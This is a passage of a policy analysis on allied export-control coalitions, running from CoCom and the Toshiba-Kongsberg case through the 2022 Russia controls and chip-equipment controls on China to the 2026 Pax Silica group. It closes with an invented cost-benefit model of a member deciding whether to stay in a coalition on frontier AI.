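Congress punished the companies anyway. According to an order reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, American government agencies could not buy from Toshiba, Kongsberg or the subsidiaries involved for three years. For later breaches, Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires import and purchasing bans of two to five years, but exempts an innocent parent company if its government had an effective control system. American law also promised nearly licence-free trade to allies with good controls, but the National Academies found that Washington had not certified any country by 1991. The allies therefore had clearer evidence that Washington would penalise breaches than that it would reward good controls.

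### Mastanduno: allies followed narrow controls

Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) distinguishes between a strategic embargo, which withholds goods that directly help an enemy's armed forces, and economic warfare, which aims to weaken its whole economy. America's allies usually supported a strategic embargo but resisted economic warfare, except during the Korean War. Mastanduno also stresses American leadership, which allies were more willing to follow when Washington kept to the agreed purpose and applied the rules to its own exporters.

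This fits the shrinking list and the quarrels over the oil pipeline and, in 1982, the gas pipeline. It also fits the 1970s, when Washington used trade to reward good Soviet behaviour. The value of the exceptions CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States requested the most exceptions while having the strictest rules, which Europeans called hypocrisy. American leadership was not the only cause, and the CIA also blamed growing Soviet production and competing suppliers outside CoCom.

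Mastanduno's distinction is harder to apply in advance. Steel pipe for an oil pipeline that supplied Soviet troops in Eastern Europe was arguably strategic. It is easy to call a control economic warfare once allies have rejected it. The chip controls are similarly ambiguous. The Dutch and the Japanese justified their lists by military risk, while Washington also wanted the largest possible lead in a technology with many civilian uses.

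CoCom ended after the Soviet threat had faded. Its members agreed on 16 November 1993 to phase it out (Lipson 1999), and the much looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it.

### Martin: allies followed costly commitments

Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, starts from the temptation to free-ride. When one country leads a sanctions campaign, the others would prefer to keep trading and let it bear the cost. The leader can threaten them or offer them something in return, but this works only if they believe it will follow through.

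Martin argues that a country leading sanctions can make itself more credible by adopting measures that hurt its own economy or by working through an international institution. It would then look weak or unreliable if it backed down, a penalty that political scientists call audience costs. In 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945, Martin found more cooperation where the leading country's own costs were higher.

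That is a correlation. The data also include only sanctions that some country imposed, so they leave out cases where a leader expected no support and gave up. Martin's estimates of how many countries would join are very imprecise.

The theory still explains some American failures well. In 1982 Washington asked Europeans to give up pipeline contracts while American farmers kept selling grain to the Soviet Union. In October 2022 it came closer to Martin's standard by restricting American chip companies before asking the Dutch and the Japanese to do the same. Its later decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China weakened that example. The January 2023 understanding also had no published text and no institution behind it, so a government could retreat from it without an obvious breach.

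Getting allies to cooperate does not ensure that controls work. Drezner (2000) reports that no statistical test had found a significant positive link between cooperation among sanctioning countries and the success of their sanctions. This may be partly because leaders need allies most in the hardest cases. CoCom's effect is also uncertain. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, quote a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics, but they think the Soviet economy's inability to spread and use new technology probably mattered more.

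### Russia, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the United States announced its controls the same day. They included two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, which covered foreign-made goods bound for Russia and set the strictest terms for the Russian armed forces. The same announcement exempted companies in 32 countries that had adopted similar controls or promised to: the 27 members of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. The EU approved its own restrictions the next day.

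South Korea was not on the list of exempt countries, so its exporters faced American licensing. Seoul announced matching controls on 28 February, and Washington exempted it on 4 March. In April, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein brought the number of exempt countries to 37. South Korea still had no exemption for chipmaking equipment years after the US first imposed controls on China. The offer was similar in both cases, so something else must explain why Seoul accepted the first within days but did not accept the second.

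The most obvious difference is the amount of trade at stake. Russia bought less than 0.1% of the world's chips, by the American industry's estimate, while China is the largest buyer of chipmaking equipment. European governments were much more careful with Russian gas, which several of them depended on, and left it out of their early sanctions.

The allies also agreed about the threat from Russia. Russian troops were attacking a European country, whereas judging the danger from Chinese chips requires a forecast of what China's armed forces will do with them. American officials had also used the months before the invasion to prepare the controls with their European counterparts. In October 2022, by contrast, they imposed chip controls on China before they had an agreement with allies.

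Russia's invasion of Ukraine also made it legally easier for allies to impose controls. The EU could adopt sanctions naming Russia and individual Russian customers. For the chip controls on China, the allies had to use ordinary export control laws, and Germany and Japan were unwilling to use those laws to single out a country.

Although allies joined the controls quickly, Western chips continued to reach Russian weapons factories through traders in Hong Kong, Turkey and other places outside the coalition. The Russian case also fits Martin's theory poorly, because cooperation was high even though the chip controls cost the United States very little. The broader sanctions cost more, so the case does not refute the theory, but the allies' shared alarm is a simpler explanation for their cooperation.

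### Which conditions mattered?

| Episode | Did allies share the aim? | What compliance cost them | American pressure or offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–53 | Yes, especially during the Korean War | Limited trade with the East | Aid, and a threat to end it | The list more than tripled |
| CoCom, 1954–58 | Less, as tension eased | Growing trade | The same threat, never used | The list fell by more than half |
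| Oil pipeline, 1962 | Mostly not | Signed contracts | Pressure through NATO | West Germany complied; Britain refused |
| Gas pipeline, 1982 | No | Billions of dollars in orders | A ban on foreign companies | Washington withdrew the ban |
| Toshiba-Kongsberg, 1987 | Yes | Better enforcement of existing rules | Threats of trade sanctions | New laws within months |
| Russia, 2022 | Yes | Few chip sales | Exemption for similar controls | Most partners joined within days |
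| Chipmaking equipment, 2023 | Partly | A large Chinese market | Persuasion and, reportedly, threats | Narrower controls after nine to eleven months |

The United States put pressure on its allies in every case, including the failures, so pressure alone cannot explain why some efforts succeeded. It worked best when allies already accepted the aim and needed a push to act on it. Japan and Norway had accepted CoCom's rules for decades, and the 1987 threats made them enforce those rules. In 1982 the European governments wanted the gas pipeline, so American threats against their companies failed.

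Seven episodes cannot show whether shared aims or low compliance costs matter more, because the two usually occurred together. Chipmaking equipment helps separate them because the Netherlands and Japan shared part of the American aim but had a great deal to lose. They agreed to control the most advanced machines while selling most of the others.

Lind and Mastanduno expect the coalition on China to be harder to hold than CoCom, because Washington cares more than its partners about security in Asia and less about trade with China. They also expect the list of controlled goods to keep growing, because American politicians gain by sounding tough, and each addition gives allied companies another reason to evade the rules. CoCom's list shrank after 1952, but the allies could veto additions to it, and they have no veto over American rules on chips.

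## What would a lasting coalition on frontier AI need?

CoCom's members could block one another's exports because they had all accepted the same lists. No group of states has agreed on such lists for AI chips, the machines that make them or the models that run on them. The closest is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

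CEPA's *Pax Silica* lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Australia among the founders. The Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission, acting for the EU, joined in June 2026. By August the group had about two dozen members.

The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* is not binding and does not mention export controls. Members say they understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on sensitive technology, and they promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports that when the Netherlands joined, its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, used the same trip to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act.

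Ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. It describes the technologies and infrastructure that members should protect, from components to ports, and proposes five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). It creates no common control list and no binding restrictions on exports to China, according to Ifeng's *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the Commission did not sign that day, though the Financial Times expected them to follow within the week. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU governments objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. The Beijing newspaper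 Science and Technology Daily called the group an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

Members can also join a rival group. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, joined Pax Silica in June and then China's AI framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, describes a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI. The draft, first reported by Reuters, told them to choose a side and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing".

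### What the EU can promise

The Commission could sign Pax Silica for the EU, but it does not issue export licences. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, the Commission updates the common control list and national authorities decide on each application. In 2024 they authorised exports worth €77.6 billion, about 3% of the goods the EU sold abroad, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). Before signing, the Commission assured member governments that Pax Silica would not affect these powers. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* adds that some governments feared Washington would try to divide them.

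The EU's common control list has become easier to change. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed EU-wide controls on items that a single country had blocked at Wassenaar. The first such additions took effect in November 2025, over Russia's objections. But the Dutch government still decides whether a particular Chinese fab gets a machine, and member states can still add their own items. The EU also has no Entity List, so it can name customers only through sanctions, which all 27 governments must approve.

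A coalition could get a common control list from Brussels, but The Hague and Berlin would have to agree to refuse the same buyers. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticizes the Commission for joining Pax Silica without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. Joining this way matters little while the declaration is non-binding, but it would be a weak basis for stricter commitments.

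### A small group with one list

In 2022 CSET proposed a new control regime for chipmaking equipment, with the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and a few other allies as members. The January 2023 understanding was a partial version of that regime, with no common list or published text.

Three members would also be too few. CSET's data show that the largest toolmakers all had factories outside their home countries, some of them in Malaysia, Thailand and China. A company can supply a restricted buyer from such a plant, as Japanese chemical makers did by producing in South Korea after 2019. A supplier group would have to include countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, or each member would have to control what its companies make abroad. Among the likely members, only the United States has a law that controls foreign production of chips.

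The allies' lack of legal power to restrict sales to particular customers and their own citizens' work is now a bigger obstacle than any lack of power to impose controls outside Wassenaar. CSIS notes that South Korea and Taiwan have partly filled the gap on citizens' work with other laws. South Korea, for instance, has used its industrial technology law to stop companies from transferring know-how to China.

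Agreeing on licences would be harder. The MATCH Act is the most detailed proposal, but it would impose a presumption of denial, which Japan refused in 2023, and limits on servicing, which the Dutch have resisted. Members could start with a rule against undercutting, which would require a government to consult any member that has refused a sale before approving that sale itself. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological technology, already has such a rule. The rule would expose backfilling without requiring anyone to name China. On servicing, members could copy the Dutch requirement for a licence to send spare parts and software updates for listed machines.

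### What members would get in return

The equipment rule already lets companies in 33 countries ship chipmaking machines without an American licence, but Pax Silica membership brings no such benefit. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and four days later Washington began requiring licences for advanced chips going there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American control system. Washington may be right that buyers in Singapore could pass chips on, but other governments can see that signing did not protect the country. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, argues that the group creates a hierarchy within the American-led system.

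An agreed content threshold would make licence-free trade more dependable. France and Germany adopted one for arms in 2019. For chipmaking tools, members could agree that the exporting government decides alone unless another member's controlled parts exceed a set share of the price. Washington would have to give up its zero threshold for members' machines. It already exempts most allies in practice, but the Bureau can withdraw the exemption alone. An agreement that required notice and consultation first would give toolmakers less reason to remove American parts as a precaution.

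Of the possible benefits, European officials have asked most openly for guaranteed access to chips and models. The Commission joined Pax Silica on the understanding that the EU–US joint statement of August 2025 guarantees its supply of advanced chips, and planned to ask Washington to confirm this. A Commission spokesman said that American measures should not discriminate against trusted partners (Euronews, 2026). The United Arab Emirates wants the same standards for every partner, "rather than having something that gets imposed", an official told Axios.

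Six months after the founders signed the promise of access, they lost access to Anthropic's models along with everyone else under the June 2026 directive. A useful guarantee would have to define what Washington may do in an emergency. It could allow the government to pause a dangerous model for everyone, Americans included, but forbid cutting off users because they are citizens of a member state. Hospitals, banks and cybersecurity agencies in member countries could keep access during a pause. The partial reopening of Mythos 5 in June shows this is workable. A president could withdraw an executive promise, so allies would have more reason to believe one that Congress had written into law.

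Washington has so far concentrated on selling American AI abroad. The American AI Exports Program aims to assemble packages of American chips, models and software for foreign buyers, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, has called the push for homegrown AI "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Allies are unlikely to agree while buying American AI comes with no assurance that the service will continue.

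### Sharing the cost of Chinese retaliation

Tan proposes that members respond together when China punishes one of them. In the Nexperia dispute, they could have threatened to restrict exports of machine tools, chemical ingredients and aircraft parts if Beijing cut off the chips. The United States and the EU each take 15% to 16% of China's exports, so they have more leverage together than either has alone. Tan concedes that the threat works only if every member always takes part. That would be difficult, since German and Japanese machine-tool makers would lose Chinese sales to defend a Dutch chip company. In 2025, Washington settled with Beijing directly instead.

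Tan also suggests that allies jointly invest in chip assembly plants outside China. The first country to leave a Chinese supplier pays the most while others wait, so moving together spreads the cost. Pax Silica has a small fund that could help. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to allocate $250 million, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much money Congress had provided. Even the full $250 million would be less than 3% of the $9 billion in ASML sales that the MATCH Act might put at risk.

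Shared intelligence would cost much less. Tan wants a network modelled on the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It would warn members of new rules in advance and study how Beijing might respond. Members could also use it to settle factual disputes. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that one of its EUV machines might have ended up in China, and ASML replied that it had never shipped one there. A joint team that had shipping records and engineers who know the machines could check such a claim. Private parties have uncovered some of the worst breaches so far, including TSMC-made parts in Huawei's processors, so governments need more technical staff.

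### Which states hold the levers over frontier AI?

| What a coalition could control | Who can control it now |
|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States; Germany for optics and lasers |
| AI chips | The United States, which claims authority over nearly all of them; Taiwan, where TSMC makes most; South Korea for their memory |
| Cloud computing | The United States, through chip licences; host countries such as Malaysia, which can inspect data centres |
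| Weights of closed models | The country where the developer is based, usually the United States or China |
| Weights of open models | Nobody, once the developer has published them |
| Access to a model over the internet | The developer's home government, if its law allows |

Washington needs its allies most for chips and the machines that make them. It can limit access to American models without their help, so they have no say in those decisions. It introduced its own rules on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it formally rescinded in November 2026. A common rule on weights would have to cover every member with a frontier developer, and it would not affect Chinese open-weight models.

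These differences leave room for a bargain. The Dutch and the Japanese could offer stricter controls on machines in return for guaranteed access to models. In July the EU and the United States were discussing a dialogue that would cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity together. The Commission said that European legislation was not up for negotiation.

### The case for acting alone

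Critics of coalitions can point to 2023, when Chinese fabs stockpiled chipmaking equipment while the Japanese and Dutch controls were pending. Most of that summer's equipment imports came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Coalition members have to negotiate, and news of the talks reaches the press, so buyers place orders before the rules take effect.

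Coalition members tend to settle on what the most reluctant government will accept. The first Dutch list left out the 1970i and 1980i, and CoCom's list shrank by more than half after the Korean War. A coalition also lets Beijing threaten whichever member has the most to lose.

Unilateral pressure has often worked faster, as it did with TSMC in 2020 and with Japan and Norway in 1987. There is also little public evidence that allied toolmakers have removed American parts in response. On this view, Washington should act first and offer exemptions to governments that follow.

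The delay in 2023 is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because Washington published its rules before it had an agreement. American and European officials prepared the controls on Russia together in advance, and the EU followed the US within a day. A coalition could also require licences from the day it announces a control and settle the details later. The Dutch showed they could stop shipments at short notice when they revoked part of ASML's licence at the end of 2023.

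Threats also worked best where allies gained something by complying, and the Dutch had more to gain than South Korea. The long-term harm from pressure is harder to measure. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, warned in April that excessive unilateral action strengthens Europe's wish to rely less on American suppliers. It also judged a grand transatlantic agreement on AI unfeasible for now. The EU's decision to join Pax Silica two months later does not disprove this, since the declaration requires so little of its signatories.

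### A member tempted to leave

Suppose a country with one large toolmaker belongs to a coalition that refuses certain machines to China. Its government compares staying with leaving:

gain from staying = value of membership + expected American penalties avoided − profit given up in China − expected Chinese retaliation

In this invented example, leaving the coalition would carry a 20% chance of American penalties costing $1 billion a year, and staying would carry a 30% chance of Chinese retaliation costing the same.

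| What the coalition offers | Value of membership | American penalties avoided | Profit given up | Chinese retaliation | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration and regular meetings | 50 | 200 | 400 | 300 | −450 |
| Also guaranteed access to chips and models | 300 | 200 | 400 | 300 | −200 |
| Also joint defence against retaliation | 300 | 200 | 400 | 75 | +25 |
| Also compensation for a quarter of lost profit | 300 | 200 | 300 | 75 | +125 |
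| A declaration and a much stronger American threat | 50 | 700 | 400 | 300 | +50 |

Joint defence is so valuable because it halves the chance of retaliation, and partners cover half of any damage that still occurs. Access and joint defence together keep the country in the coalition, but no single benefit does.

A threat alone also works at first, if Washington raises the chance of penalties from 20% to 70%. But the country then has a strong reason to reduce its dependence on American technology. If it halves the damage Washington can do, it would be $300 million a year better off outside the coalition when it faces only the threat. With the full package of benefits, it would still gain $25 million by staying.

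The package depends on trust, because guaranteed access adds $250 million a year only if the government is sure that Washington will honour it. If the government thinks the chance is one in two, the guarantee is worth $125 million a year and the government no longer gains by staying. Another sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026 could therefore lead a member to leave the coalition, even if every other promise held.
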